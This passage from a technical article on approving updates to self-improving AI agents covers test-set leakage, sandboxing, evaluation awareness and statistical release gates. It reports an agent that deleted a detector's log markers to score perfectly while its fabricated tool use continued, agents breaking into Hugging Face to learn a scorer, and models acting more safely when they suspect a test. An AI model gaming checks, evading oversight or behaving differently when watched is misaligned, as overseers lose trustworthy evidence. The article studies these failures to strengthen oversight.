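A hidden set can also leak through its scores. Suppose the agent drafts twenty rewordings of its replacement rule, none better than the current one, and the shop scores each on the same 200 hidden complaints. Suppose each rewording changes the outcome of 36 complaints at random, the same number on which the candidate and the incumbent differed earlier. The measured gain of each rewording will then typically be off by about 3 points in either direction, and the best of the twenty will appear to gain between 5 and 6 points on average. The agent never reads the complaints, but choosing the top scorer still fits its rule to these particular 200, and the fit builds up if the next round starts from that winner.

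Wei and colleagues warn that neither keeping the tests secret nor correcting for the number of comparisons removes this dependence. They point to Self-Harness, which reuses its held-out regression tests throughout the search for better versions. HarnessBank, which they also discuss, screens candidates on its training tasks but keeps a separate final test. This is safer, as long as the final test's results aren't used in another round of search.

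Reporting only whether a candidate passed slows the leak, because a single verdict reveals far less than an exact score or a list of failed cases. It also frustrates developers, who can't tell a near miss from a severe failure. The shop can ease this by building its development set the same way as its audit set and letting developers see everything in the development set. Repeated verdicts still leak information about the audit set, and statistical theory can put limits on how many can safely be reported.

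Information about the test sets can also reach the system through people. A developer who hears over lunch that the candidate failed on sold-out products will probably write a sentence about sold-out products, and file permissions can't prevent that. The shop can put someone else, such as the support supervisor, in charge of the audit set and withhold the credentials from developers, though this may be impossible in a business with one engineer. Lonkar recommends logging every audit, including the candidate, the cases, the grader version, the scoring rules and any result that reached the process that writes candidates. The log helps with later investigations, but it depends on people recording what they said to each other.

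The new cases that Lonkar requires after a repair must replace the whole audit set, including the cases the candidate passed. Suppose the replacement rule fails because it offers customers new lamps that have sold out. A developer adds an exception for sold-out products and leaves the rest of the rule alone because it passed. If the rule passed some of those cases by luck, it will pass them by luck again in a second run.

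The used cases are still useful in the development set, but they are hard to replace. A shop that receives 150 complaints about damaged goods a month collects 1,800 a year, enough for nine audits of 200 fresh cases each. It could run more audits by drawing the cases for each one at random from a larger pool. Some cases would then be reused, so the pool would still lose its value as a test, but more slowly.

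### Files, graders and logs

Agents that can run code need technical barriers. The candidate usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains neither the answers nor the grader's code, and receives one case at a time. The grader runs elsewhere, under credentials that the candidate doesn't have.

The candidate should also be read-only. Before testing, the owner of the audit set can compute a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the weights, instructions, memory and tools. If the hash is the same on release day, nobody has changed those files since the test. The hash doesn't cover what the agent fetches while it runs. A provider may update a rented model without renaming it, and a web page the agent consults may change.

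Sandboxes can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to understand how the test's scorer worked, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Isolating the grader also achieves little if the candidate produces the evidence that the grader reads. *Scientific CI/CD for Self-Modifying Discovery Agents* anticipates systems that first revise their prompts and tools and eventually their evaluators. It proposes treating every self-modification as a high-risk software change that goes live only after passing tests on protected data. Pu and colleagues warn that if the system can change the criteria, a higher score may just mean that the test now measures something else.

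### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the main documented case of a self-modifying agent that raised its score by defeating a check. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with tests on coding benchmarks.

Their system starts with one coding agent that can run commands and edit files. The agent runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. In each round, the system picks one or more agents from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. Each selected agent studies the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The modified agent then attempts a set of coding tasks and joins the archive if it still works and can still edit code. The model's weights never change,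 and the agents cannot alter the rules for selecting agents or maintaining the archive.

The archive has a lower bar for entry than an update gate would. The system keeps agents that score worse than their parents because later modifications may build on them. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% at the start. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the share solved rose from 14% to 38%. The agents had developed more precise editing tools. They had also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

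Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best Polyglot agents on the whole benchmark, where the first scored 14.2% and the best scored 30.7%. The gain was 24 points on the tasks that guided the search and 16.5 points on the full benchmark, which includes those tasks. With only 50 tasks, chance could explain a gap of this size, but choosing the highest-scoring agent also tends to produce a gap in this direction. The SWE-bench figure was not checked this way and comes from tasks that the search used.

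Testing each agent on the benchmark it was not developed on gives better evidence of real improvement. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, nearly as many as the agent developed on Polyglot. The agent developed on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, a small gain over the original agent's 20%. Neither search had used the other benchmark, so these gains cannot come from fitting that benchmark's tasks.

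The agent defeated the check in a separate experiment on made-up tool use. The original agent sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result as plain text without running anything. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, describes a log that showed software tests passing, although they had never been run. The agent later read its own log and treated the code as tested.

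The researchers asked the system to fix this fault and scored each new version on three tasks. A version earned up to 1 point per task if the detector found no made-up tool use, and up to 2 if the model also used real tools in every call. The detector relied on markers that the agent's code wrote into the log whenever a tool ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call.

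In 150 rounds, one version averaged 1.67 legitimately, partly by recognising invented results and deleting them. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Despite an instruction to leave them alone, it had removed the markers the detector relied on, so the fault remained but was no longer detected. A gate based only on scores would have ranked the second version higher.

Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the checking code from the agent while it modified itself, because they saw more of this behaviour when the code was visible. They don't report how often it occurred in either condition. Hiding the code didn't prevent the problem, since the perfect score came from a run in which it was hidden. The more basic weakness seems to be that the agent could edit the code that produced the evidence. A logger the agent couldn't edit would have kept recording real tool calls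 however the agent modified itself.

The researchers caught the false success because the archive keeps a record of every change. Sakana AI says that this instance was easy to detect and that preventing such attempts needs more work. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. Their evidence shows that a system can defeat a check it can't read, but it comes from a small experiment with an old model, so a company can't use it to estimate how often its own agent would cheat.

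### Separating the proposer from the judge

OpenETA applies this kind of separation to robots. *ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as open-source software in which a language model chooses one action at a time and a separate program, the runtime, checks and carries out each one. The model may propose changes to its written guidance based on earlier successes and failures, but it cannot rewrite its tools, controllers or safety rules.

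The model writes each proposal without access to evaluation results. The runtime first rejects any proposal that breaks a fixed rule, for example by storing an object's coordinates instead of a method for finding it. A reviewer then examines the proposal in a separate context from the one that produced it. If the reviewer approves, the runtime repeats the original task with and without the change, using the same random seed, and then moves on to held-out tasks. Only the runtime can promote the change, and it does so only if the change reproduces the original success and improves results on the held-out tasks with no new safety violation.

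The software also protects the grader. The simulator tracks the position of every object but passes on only what the robot is supposed to observe. The software counts a success only when the official reward arrives with identifiers that match the current run, so an ordinary tool cannot issue its own reward.

No proposal passed every stage. One was a playbook copied from a successful run, and the robot succeeded in 1 of 30 attempts with it and 4 of 30 without it. Another study revised the robot's guidance over three rounds. In one run, the number of tasks solved out of ten went from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so an operator who stopped after the second round might have kept a useless change.

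These results show that the gate can reject bad updates, but not that it would approve a good one, because there may have been no good ones to find. Chen, Huai and colleagues also disclose that they designed each of their five studies after looking at the one before. Their choice of what to try next therefore depended on the evaluation results, even though the model had no access to those results while writing proposals.

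Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, puts the separation into rules that a program can check. He writes the acceptance test for each new feature before the feature itself, so the system faces a target that it did not choose. Every release must also preserve the same six rules:

- An action reaches the outside world by only one path, and only with a single-use token that authorises it.
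- The system may tighten its own policy, but only a human may loosen it.
- Every decision by a model or a person leaves a record that reveals tampering.
- The controls work from fingerprints of content, so they need not store the content.
- Optional features cost nothing until somebody uses them.
- The test for a feature exists before its code.

A program checks the first rule by going through all 291 possible states of a simplified model of the system. It verifies that no action happens without a valid token, that no token works twice, and that an agent stops acting once a supervisor has paused it or shut it down.

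A later release adds five checks on self-improvement. The gate must accept only a strict, verified gain that has also survived simulated attacks. The part that proposes changes cannot edit the acceptance criteria, and operators must be able to reverse any change in one step. The gate must not base a decision on stale tests alone, and it must use externally verified answers, whatever confidence the model reports. As worded, the rule about stale tests would still permit a suite with one new case among hundreds of old ones.

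Soni also tests the checker. For each property that the program verifies, he builds a version of the system that violates it and requires the checker to catch the fault. This is useful because a gate that approves everything because of a bug appears to work until a bad update arrives. The shop could do the same by submitting a rule that reveals customers' addresses and confirming that its gate rejects it.

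In a trial with a small language model, held-out accuracy rose from 20% to 70% with the gate in place. The gate rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate. Soni acknowledges that his exhaustive checks cover small models of the control logic and leave out the parts that learn. He also acknowledges that the accuracy figures come from a single run and that every number in the paper comes from his own tests.

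### When the model recognises a test

Even a perfectly hidden case can look like a test. Customers rarely write tidy paragraphs about refund limits, and a model that has read many evaluations may notice when a message seems artificial. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced models can often tell when they are being evaluated. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced suspicion of being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation.

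*SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control simulated robots, compared episodes in which a model appeared to suspect it was being tested with episodes in which it didn't. Among hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, models appeared suspicious in 19% of single-reply episodes and 6% of those in which they acted step by step. Most of the suspicious episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which behaved unsafely in 24% of episodes when it appeared suspicious and 39% when it didn't. The other two models with openly available weights also behaved unsafely less often when they appeared suspicious.

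This could distort an approval decision. If suspicion causes the whole difference between 39% and 24%, and the incumbent is suspicious in 10% of test cases, its measured rate of unsafe behaviour is 37.5%. An update that raised suspicion to 60% of cases would lower the measured rate to 30%, although the system would treat real customers exactly as before.

Suspicion may explain only part of the difference, since an obviously dangerous task could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. Suspicion also doesn't always lead to caution. In one *SayDo* episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be the right answer, but it still carried out the hazardous instruction.

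Reading a model's reasoning won't always reveal whether it suspects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cautions that the rates at which models voice suspicion may be unreliable. It cites work suggesting that models may act more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, without mentioning a test. *The Evaluation Differential* describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research group, in which training against bad behaviour reduced covert actions but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from that awareness.

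The shop can build its cases from real conversations, with the spelling mistakes left in, and count signs of suspicion separately for the candidate and the incumbent. *EvalDetectBench* also measures how easily models can identify a given benchmark as a test, which could help the shop find its most artificial cases. A low score would be reassuring only for the models tested, since a newer one might identify the benchmark more easily. *The Evaluation Differential* argues for narrower safety claims wherever behaviour depends on the test setting. The shop could accurately say that the agent broke no rule in 1,000 test cases, but not that it will break none with customers.

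### The cost of secrecy

A hidden test is hard for outsiders to check. If the shop announces that its agent passed 1,000 secret safety cases, a customer cannot tell whether those cases were demanding or whether half of them had broken graders. Anyone can look for faults in a public benchmark, but they can also train on it.

Without revealing the live cases, the shop can publish how it collected them, how many there are of each kind, and a hash of the whole set before testing begins. When it retires the set, it can release the cases, and outsiders can use the hash to confirm that nobody has altered them since the hash was published. They can then judge whether the test was fair, though only after the update has been in use for some time.

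A trusted third party can test an update sooner. It would keep the audit set, receive the frozen candidate, run the test, and return a verdict with perhaps a few totals. Developers could not see the cases, and someone other than the developers could vouch for the result to the public. Soni likewise calls outsourced grading the honest answer to the weakness of his own evidence. He plans to set the thresholds before launch and to invite outsiders to attack the system, with a program judging the results, but he had completed neither project when he published.

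Outside access is possible even at a large AI company. For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. They reported that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had this access to investigate a past incident, but a custodian of test sets would need it regularly.

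To use an outside custodian, the shop would have to hand over an agent whose memory may contain customers' details to people who may know little about the shop's refund policy. The custodian might also depend on the shop's fees. An agent that proposes hundreds of changes in a single run cannot wait for an outside body to examine each one, so the shop might reserve outside audits for major releases and judge small changes itself. Whoever holds the test cases, every verdict gives the shop a little information about them, so the custodian must also limit how often it gives verdicts.

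## What statistical theory says a pass proves

The shop's replacement rule passed all three raw checks, with a 6-point gain on 200 complaints, 9 failures on 300 old tasks and no violations in 1,000 safety cases. A confidence bound on each result gives the worst true value reasonably compatible with it. The bound holds only if the cases are independent draws from the requests the shop cares about and nobody used them to write the rule.

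### Bounds on the shop's three results

On the transfer set, only the 36 complaints that one version solved and the other failed help to tell the two apart. The candidate solved 24 of them and failed 12. If the rule made no difference overall, each of the 36 would be like a coin toss. The *sign test* gives the probability of getting at least 24 heads in 36 fair tosses, which is about 3.3%. Researchers usually treat anything below 5% as evidence of a real gain, so the rule passes, but a split of 23 to 13 would have given 6.6% and failed.

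The 3.3% is the chance that a useless rule would do this well, not the chance that this rule is useless. Suppose the agent drafts 100 rules and only 5 are good. Even if all 5 pass a test at the 5% level, about 5 of the 95 useless rules will pass too, so about half of the rules that pass will be useless.

The same data show, with 95% confidence, that the gain is at least 1 point. This is enough because the shop required only some gain, but it would not have met a requirement of 3 points. The apparent harm in complicated cases is less certain than the overall gain. The incumbent won 7 of the 9 deciding complaints there, and it would win at least that many about 9% of the time if the two systems were equally likely to win each one.

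For the retention set, the upper 95% bound is the loss rate at which 9 or fewer failures in 300 would happen only 5% of the time. That rate is about 5.2%, just over the shop's 5% margin. With 8 failures, the bound would have been 4.8% and the candidate would have passed on this set. The calculation is simple because the old version solved all 300 tasks. If it had failed some, the bound would also have to allow for tasks that only the candidate solves.

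For the safety set, suppose the agent breaks a rule in a fraction *v* of such cases. The chance of 1,000 clean results is then (1 − *v*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *v* is about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean cases are compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3/*n*. If 10,000 customers a month put the agent in situations like these, it could break a rule 30 times a month and still have a 5% chance of a perfect test. The bound is far weaker for the situations that the update is most likely to affect. If only five of the 1,000 cases involve damaged goods, five clean results are compatible with a violation rate of 45% in those situations.

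| Set | Raw result | 95% bound | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | +6 points | gain of at least 1 point | above 0 | pass |
| Retention | −3% | loss of up to 5.2% | at most 5% | unproven |
| Safety | 0 violations | rate of up to 0.3% | 0 violations in the set | pass |

The shop has therefore neither shown nor ruled out that the rule breaks too many old tasks. Lonkar keeps the incumbent after either an inconclusive result like this one or a proven loss, but recommends recording which one occurred, because a developer should respond differently to a shortage of test cases than to a proven loss.

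After a near miss, adding retention tasks can lower the bound. If the failure rate stayed at 3%, 400 tasks would be enough to bring the bound below 5%. But a shop that keeps checking as it adds tasks, and stops at the first favourable result, gives a harmful update many chances to pass. Lonkar allows extra cases only if the shop planned for them in advance or uses a test that stays valid under repeated checking.

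The shop can allow a 5% chance of a false pass on each of the three sets, rather than dividing 5% among them. An update that doesn't meet one requirement can be approved only if it passes the test for that requirement, which has at most a 5% chance of happening, however the update does on the others. But requiring an update to pass every test also rejects more good updates. If a good update has a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it passes all of them only 73% of the time.

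### Why one test set can't judge many candidates

These bounds apply to one candidate. If the shop tests 20 useless rewordings, each on its own fresh complaints and each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each rewording must then pass at the 0.25% level, which means winning at least 27 of 36 deciding complaints.

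The correction also works when all 20 rewordings are tested on the same complaints, as long as someone wrote all 20 before seeing any results. But an agent that improves itself uses one candidate's results to write the next, so later candidates depend on the test set. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how large the error can be in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels with better than 50% accuracy. They used half the points for training and reserved the other half, the holdout, for testing. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in the training half and kept only those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout. The analyst then built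 a classifier that predicted each label by a vote of the 500 most strongly correlated attributes. It scored over 63% on the holdout.

Checking a single attribute on held-out data does little harm. But the analyst kept only the attributes that passed, which selected hundreds of small coincidences in the holdout, and then used the same holdout to measure their combined effect. An agent that keeps whichever edits raise its test score does much the same.

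### Reusing a test set safely

Reusing a test weakens it more when the developer learns more from each result. Suppose a developer has received *k* verdicts, each a yes or no. There are at most 2^*k* possible sequences of verdicts, and each would lead the developer to submit one particular candidate next. If the test wrongly passes any fixed candidate with probability at most *β*, it wrongly passes the one actually submitted with probability at most 2^*k* × *β*. So a test can stay valid after repeated use if it reveals little and requires much stronger evidence for a pass.

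Dwork and colleagues use this argument and a related one from data privacy to build a reusable holdout. Their main method, Thresholdout, compares a candidate's training score with its holdout score. If the two are close, the developer gets back only the training score, which she already knew. If they differ, she gets the holdout score with random noise added, and this answer counts toward a fixed limit. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Thresholdout, it prevented the overfitting.

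Thresholdout's guarantee requires far more data than a shop has. With the constants in the proof, guaranteeing 20 answers to within 5 points at 95% confidence takes about 4.5 million holdout cases, even if no candidate overfits. The experiment used 10,000 holdout cases and looser settings than the proof requires. Thresholdout may therefore work well in practice with much smaller sets, but a shop using it that way would be relying on experience rather than the theorem.

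*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents an algorithm for machine-learning competitions in which teams submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The algorithm releases a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise, the team sees its previous best score. With a step of 10 points, a team can see about ten improvements at most, however many entries it submits, which limits what the leaderboard can reveal about the test data.

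The possible error grows with the square root of the number of entries under the scoring that the competition host Kaggle used. It grows far more slowly under the Ladder, roughly with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Ten times as many test cases reduce the Ladder's error bound by a factor of only about 2.2. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, raised this factor to about 2.5 with a randomised version.

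The Ladder gets these results by estimating only the best score so far, rather than the score of every entry. That could be enough for an update gate, which mainly needs to know whether a candidate beats the incumbent. But the theorem still requires a large evaluation set, with more than 4,000 cases needed to keep the reported best within 20 points of the truth after 20 entries, with 95% confidence.

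Feng, Pennello and colleagues study the problem closest to the shop's in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022). Four of the six researchers worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, and they had in mind medical software, for which good test data are scarce and developers want to make frequent small changes. In their method, the developer learns only whether each modification was approved.

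With 20 modifications, there are 2^20 − 1, or about a million, candidates that the developer might submit, depending on the verdicts along the way. A Bonferroni correction has to cover all of them, including those never submitted. On the shop's 36 deciding complaints, a rewording would then have to win 34 to 2. This also helps explain the warning from Wei and colleagues that correcting for the number of comparisons does not remove the dependence on the test set. Dividing by 20 accounts for the candidates the shop tested, but not for those it would have tested after different verdicts.

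The shop can avoid most of this penalty by retiring the test set at the first approval. Every verdict before then is a "no", so the agent can see only one possible sequence of verdicts, and its 20 attempts can be treated as if it had written them in advance. Dividing by 20 is then enough, provided that the agent learns nothing from the test set except the verdicts.

Feng and colleagues want to keep testing after an approval, and they reduce the correction for repeated testing in other ways. When the gate approves a modification, their method passes that modification's share of the permitted error on to later tests. This is safe because a correct approval uses up none of the permitted error, and after a wrong one, the error the method is meant to prevent has already happened. They also use a smaller correction when the models are similar. Twenty near-copies of one model tend to pass or fail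 together, so testing them carries less risk than testing twenty unrelated models. In the most powerful version, the developer writes an update plan in advance, and the correction shrinks the more closely the real updates follow it.

One simulation started from the best possible model, so every change made it worse. A simulated developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases and pushed further in any direction that the gate approved. A gate that tested each change separately at the 10% level approved at least one bad change 75% of the time. By the end, it had certified an improvement of at least 0.02 in the model's AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one), but the AUC had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected methods kept the chance of any bad approval to about 10%.

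A second simulation tested whether the corrected methods still approve good changes. The developer kept retraining a model on new data, which usually helped, and could submit up to 15 versions for testing on 800 cases. The plain Bonferroni correction approved 2 versions on average. The Bonferroni correction with a written plan approved 5.5, ending with an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.75. The methods ranked in the same order when tested on hospital records, with models that predicted dangerous drops in blood pressure. These experiments used small statistical models with numerical inputs. A language-model agent can write candidates in many more ways, and whoever tunes it would have to avoid looking at the failed cases.

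### Keeping selection and the safety test apart

If there is enough data to split, a simpler method avoids the problem. Thomas and colleagues described it in 2019 as part of what they call Seldonian algorithms. The user first specifies which behaviour is unacceptable and how small its probability must be. The algorithm then divides its data into two parts. It uses one part to search without restriction for the best candidate, and the other only to test the chosen candidate.

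The safety test calculates a high-confidence bound on the unwanted behaviour. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found". The algorithm can test only one candidate, so its search may use the test's strictness and number of cases to avoid candidates that are likely to fail, but it may not use the cases themselves.

At the shop, the agent could compare 20 rewordings on 300 development complaints and submit only the winner to the 200 in the audit set. The ordinary sign test would then be valid without correction, because the agent would be testing only one candidate on the audit set. The winner might have done well on the 300 complaints partly by chance, but that wouldn't bias its result on the other 200.

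However, cases used for testing cannot be used for improvement. The guarantee also covers only one attempt. If the algorithm finds no solution and the shop adjusts the search and retries it on the same 200 complaints, it is again reusing data adaptively.

### A test that works like a bet

An agent that proposes hundreds of changes can't wait for a full audit of each one. PACE, ZayxShawn's acceptance test, uses fewer cases because it checks the evidence after each one and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary sign test would not be valid if used this way.

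The test treats each comparison as a bet. It starts with a wealth of 1 and ignores cases on which the two versions tie. On every other case it bets half of its current wealth on the candidate, which multiplies the wealth by 1.5 if the candidate wins and by 0.5 if the incumbent wins. The gate approves the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the cases run out first.

The number 20 comes from a short argument. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins each deciding case with a probability of at most one half. The average multiplier is then at most

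½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1

so the wealth doesn't grow on average, and no stopping rule can change that. Now suppose the gambler always quits on reaching 20, and that this happens with probability *q*. Her average final wealth is at least 20*q*, since she ends with 20 or more in those runs and can't go below zero in the others. But the average can't exceed 1, so *q* is at most 1/20. A useless candidate therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being approved, however often the gate checks.

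Eight straight wins are enough, because 1.5^8 is about 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. The replacement rule, with 24 wins and 12 losses, ends with

1.5^24 × 0.5^12 ≈ 4.1

The gate would reject the rule unless the wealth had reached 20 along the way, even though the sign test gave a p-value of 3.3%. With 12 losses, the rule would have needed 28 wins to pass, because a test that can be stopped at any time requires stronger evidence.

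The order of the cases doesn't affect the final wealth, but it can affect the decision. If the rule's first eight deciding complaints had all been wins, the gate would have approved it immediately, without counting the 12 losses. The 5% limit still holds, because it already allows for lucky starts. But the shop has to put the complaints in random order before it runs any of them, because someone who could choose the order could get almost any candidate approved.

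The size of the bet also affects which improvements the test can detect. When each bet stakes half the wealth, a win and a loss together leave the wealth lower than it started, so it grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the deciding cases. The gate will usually reject a candidate that wins 60%, even though it is a real improvement, however many cases it has. Smaller bets would detect such candidates but take longer to approve clearly better ones. The shop can choose the stake, as long as it does so in advance.

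ZayxShawn states that the 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. If an agent proposes 300 useless changes, the limit allows 15 false approvals on average, and an unlucky run could have more. To keep the chance of any false approval among the 300 to at most 5%, a team could raise the threshold from 20 to 6,000. A candidate would then need 22 straight wins.

A more serious weakness is that PACE runs its tests on a development set that it reuses every round, so earlier results on those cases can influence the next candidate. The argument assumes that a useless candidate has no more than an even chance of winning each deciding case, and reuse can break that assumption. Suppose the agent has seen eight of the complaints and writes a rule that fits only those eight. If they come up first, the rule gets the eight wins it needs and the gate approves it. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem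 doesn't cover this and treats the effect of reuse as an empirical question. The betting test would have a firmer basis on an audit set.

PACE also tests only for improvement. The shop would still need separate tests for its retention margin and its safety limits.

### Fresh cases and a grader that flatters

Lonkar's framework, Evidence-Governed Evolution, addresses both weaknesses of PACE by testing every candidate on fresh cases and limiting the chance of even one false approval over the agent's lifetime. It also corrects for a grader that scores the candidate too favorably, which none of the methods above do.

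For each thing that the shop measures, the framework calculates a lower bound on the candidate's true advantage:

*L* = *d* − √(2 ln(1/*e*) / *n*) − *b* − √(8 ln(1/*c*) / *m*)

*d* is the average gain according to the everyday grader on *n* audit cases, and *b* is the average amount by which that grader overstates the gain, measured on *m* separate calibration cases. The two square roots allow for chance variation in these averages, and *e* and *c* are the error probabilities that the framework permits for each. The gate applies Lonkar's acceptance rule with *L* in place of the raw differences, so *L* must be at least *δ* for one main goal and at least −*ε* for every protected ability.

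To measure *b*, the shop needs a more trustworthy way of grading, which Lonkar calls the reference procedure. Suppose a language model grades the shop's conversations and finds a gain of 12 points. The support supervisor then grades a separate sample by hand, and on that sample the language model finds a gain 5 points higher than she does. The corrected gain is 7 points, before any allowance for chance. Lonkar repeats this calibration for every candidate, because an update can change how the agent writes, and a grader that scored the old style accurately may overrate the new one.

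The framework divides the total permitted error *α* over all candidates. Candidate number *j* gets, for each of *R* measures,

*e* = *c* = 3*α* / (π² *j*² *R*)

For an unlimited sequence of candidates, these shares add up to exactly *α*, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. With *α* at 5%, the chance that the gate ever approves a candidate that falls short of its statistical requirements is at most 5%. PACE, by contrast, could allow 15 false approvals among 300 useless candidates without exceeding its limit. The stronger guarantee requires stricter tests for later candidates, and the count can't restart after a rejection. A bridge test for replacing the reference version also adds one to the count.

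The guarantee requires a great many cases. Lonkar derives sample sizes that are sufficient for a good candidate to pass with high probability:

*n* ≥ 8 ln(1/*e*) / (*λ*² *g*²)  and  *m* ≥ 32 ln(1/*c*) / ((1 − *λ*)² *g*²)

The gap *g* is how far the candidate's true result lies above the threshold, and *λ* divides that gap between the uncertainty of the audit and that of the calibration. With two measures, a gap of 10 points, an even split and a total error of 5%, *e* and *c* are both about 0.76% for the first candidate, which needs about 15,600 audit cases and 62,500 calibration cases per measure. The tenth candidate needs about 30,400 and 121,400 per measure. These totals double unless both measures can use the same cases.

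With 150 damage complaints a month, the shop would need more than 43 years to collect the cases for one measure of its first candidate. The supervisor would have to grade both versions' replies on every calibration case. That is 125,000 replies, or about two years of full-time work at two minutes each. The retention test would need even more cases, because with a 5% margin, an update that does no harm has a gap of only 5 points, and halving the gap quadruples the number of cases.

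Much of this burden comes from the choice of formula rather than the problem itself. Lonkar uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any scores within a fixed range and so must allow for the most variable ones. On the shop's 200 complaints, it gives a lower bound of −11 points for the gain at the 5% level, while a calculation that accounts for the number of ties gives +1. Lonkar notes that bounds which use the observed variance can be tighter. Calibration is also unnecessary when the everyday grader is already the reference procedure, such as a program that checks the database for a refund.

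Wei and colleagues give a similar rule that reduces the testing work in two ways. First, one fresh set can serve all the candidates in a round, as long as the agent has fixed them before the shop draws the cases. For up to 20 candidates in each of 12 rounds, a measured gain of 6 points would then need about 4,700 fresh cases per round. Second, they assume a known limit *η* on the grader's error instead of measuring it for each candidate, and require an extra 2*η* of gain. If the grader could be wrong by 3 points on each version, this extra requirement would cancel a 6-point gain. Somebody also still has to justify the assumed limit.

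Lonkar tested the calibration step in a simulation. Each of 3,000 campaigns had ten candidates, each equally likely to gain 25 points or lose 10. A candidate had to gain at least 5 points to pass. The grader added 0, 10 or 25 points to every candidate's gain. At the highest bias, a rule with the same bounds but no calibration approved at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. The calibrated rule approved none in any condition.

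The result follows almost directly from the set-up, because a harmful candidate with 25 points added appears to gain 15. That is well above the threshold, so the uncorrected rule approves practically every one. About 3 campaigns in 3,000 should contain no harmful candidates by chance, which probably accounts for the exceptions. With a bias of 10 points, harmful candidates appeared to gain nothing, and the uncorrected rule approved none of them. Larger samples didn't help at the highest bias, because they make the score more precise but don't reduce its bias.

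Because the calibrated rule is cautious, it approved only between 53% and 76% of the good candidates at the smallest sample size, 5,000 audit cases and 5,000 calibration cases. It approved all of them at 20,000 and above. The simulation used no real agent. Lonkar calls it a statistical stress test and says that a study with a working agent is still necessary.

### What no bound covers

A bound applies only to measured behaviour. If the shop doesn't test how its agent treats a customer whose parcel went to a neighbour, the replacement rule could ruin those conversations without changing any test result. Rare disasters, such as a wrong answer about an overheating charger, can also go unnoticed in an average, so Lonkar recommends setting separate limits for such disasters.

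Bounds also assume that future requests resemble the test cases. That can stop being true if the shop changes its courier or starts selling furniture. The update itself can also change what customers do. People who learn that reporting damage brings a quick replacement may report it more often, sometimes falsely, and a sample of last month's complaints could not have included those reports. Lonkar suggests watching for such shifts and, when one occurs, suspending automatic approval until there is a new, representative audit set.

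The correction for a grader that inflates scores fails in the same way if the calibration cases are unrepresentative. In another simulation by Lonkar, every candidate update was harmful, and the grader inflated scores by 25 points on the audit cases but only 5 on the calibration cases. Even with 100,000 cases of each kind, the calibrated rule approved at least one harmful update in each of the 3,000 campaigns.

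The reference procedure can be wrong too. If the supervisor marks every replacement offer as correct without checking whether the item is in stock, the calibration will adjust the language model's grades to match her mistake. More cases would only narrow the bound around the wrong value.

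## How small losses add up over many approvals

If each update is compared only with the version it replaces, an agent can get much worse without any update being rejected. For example, if the shop's agent answers 90% of invoice questions correctly and each update is allowed to lose up to 2 points, its accuracy could fall to 70% after ten approvals. Larger test sets wouldn't prevent this, because each 2-point loss is within the limit even when measured perfectly. Comparing every update with the same fixed version keeps the total allowed loss at 2 points, however many updates are approved.

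Losing all 20 points is the worst case. If the side effects on invoice questions were good as often as bad, many would cancel out. A steady decline is more likely when the updates share a cause of harm, for example when a developer keeps trimming the agent's instructions to save money.

Updates that are harmless separately can also do damage together. One rule might require the shop's agent to offer a replacement before a refund, and another might forbid sending a second parcel while a complaint is open. A customer with a broken lamp could then get neither a replacement nor a refund. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a guard against this. The guard replays every test case with all the current rules active and reports a failure if any case drops by a set amount on any measure, even if other results improve.

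### Bio-creep in medicine

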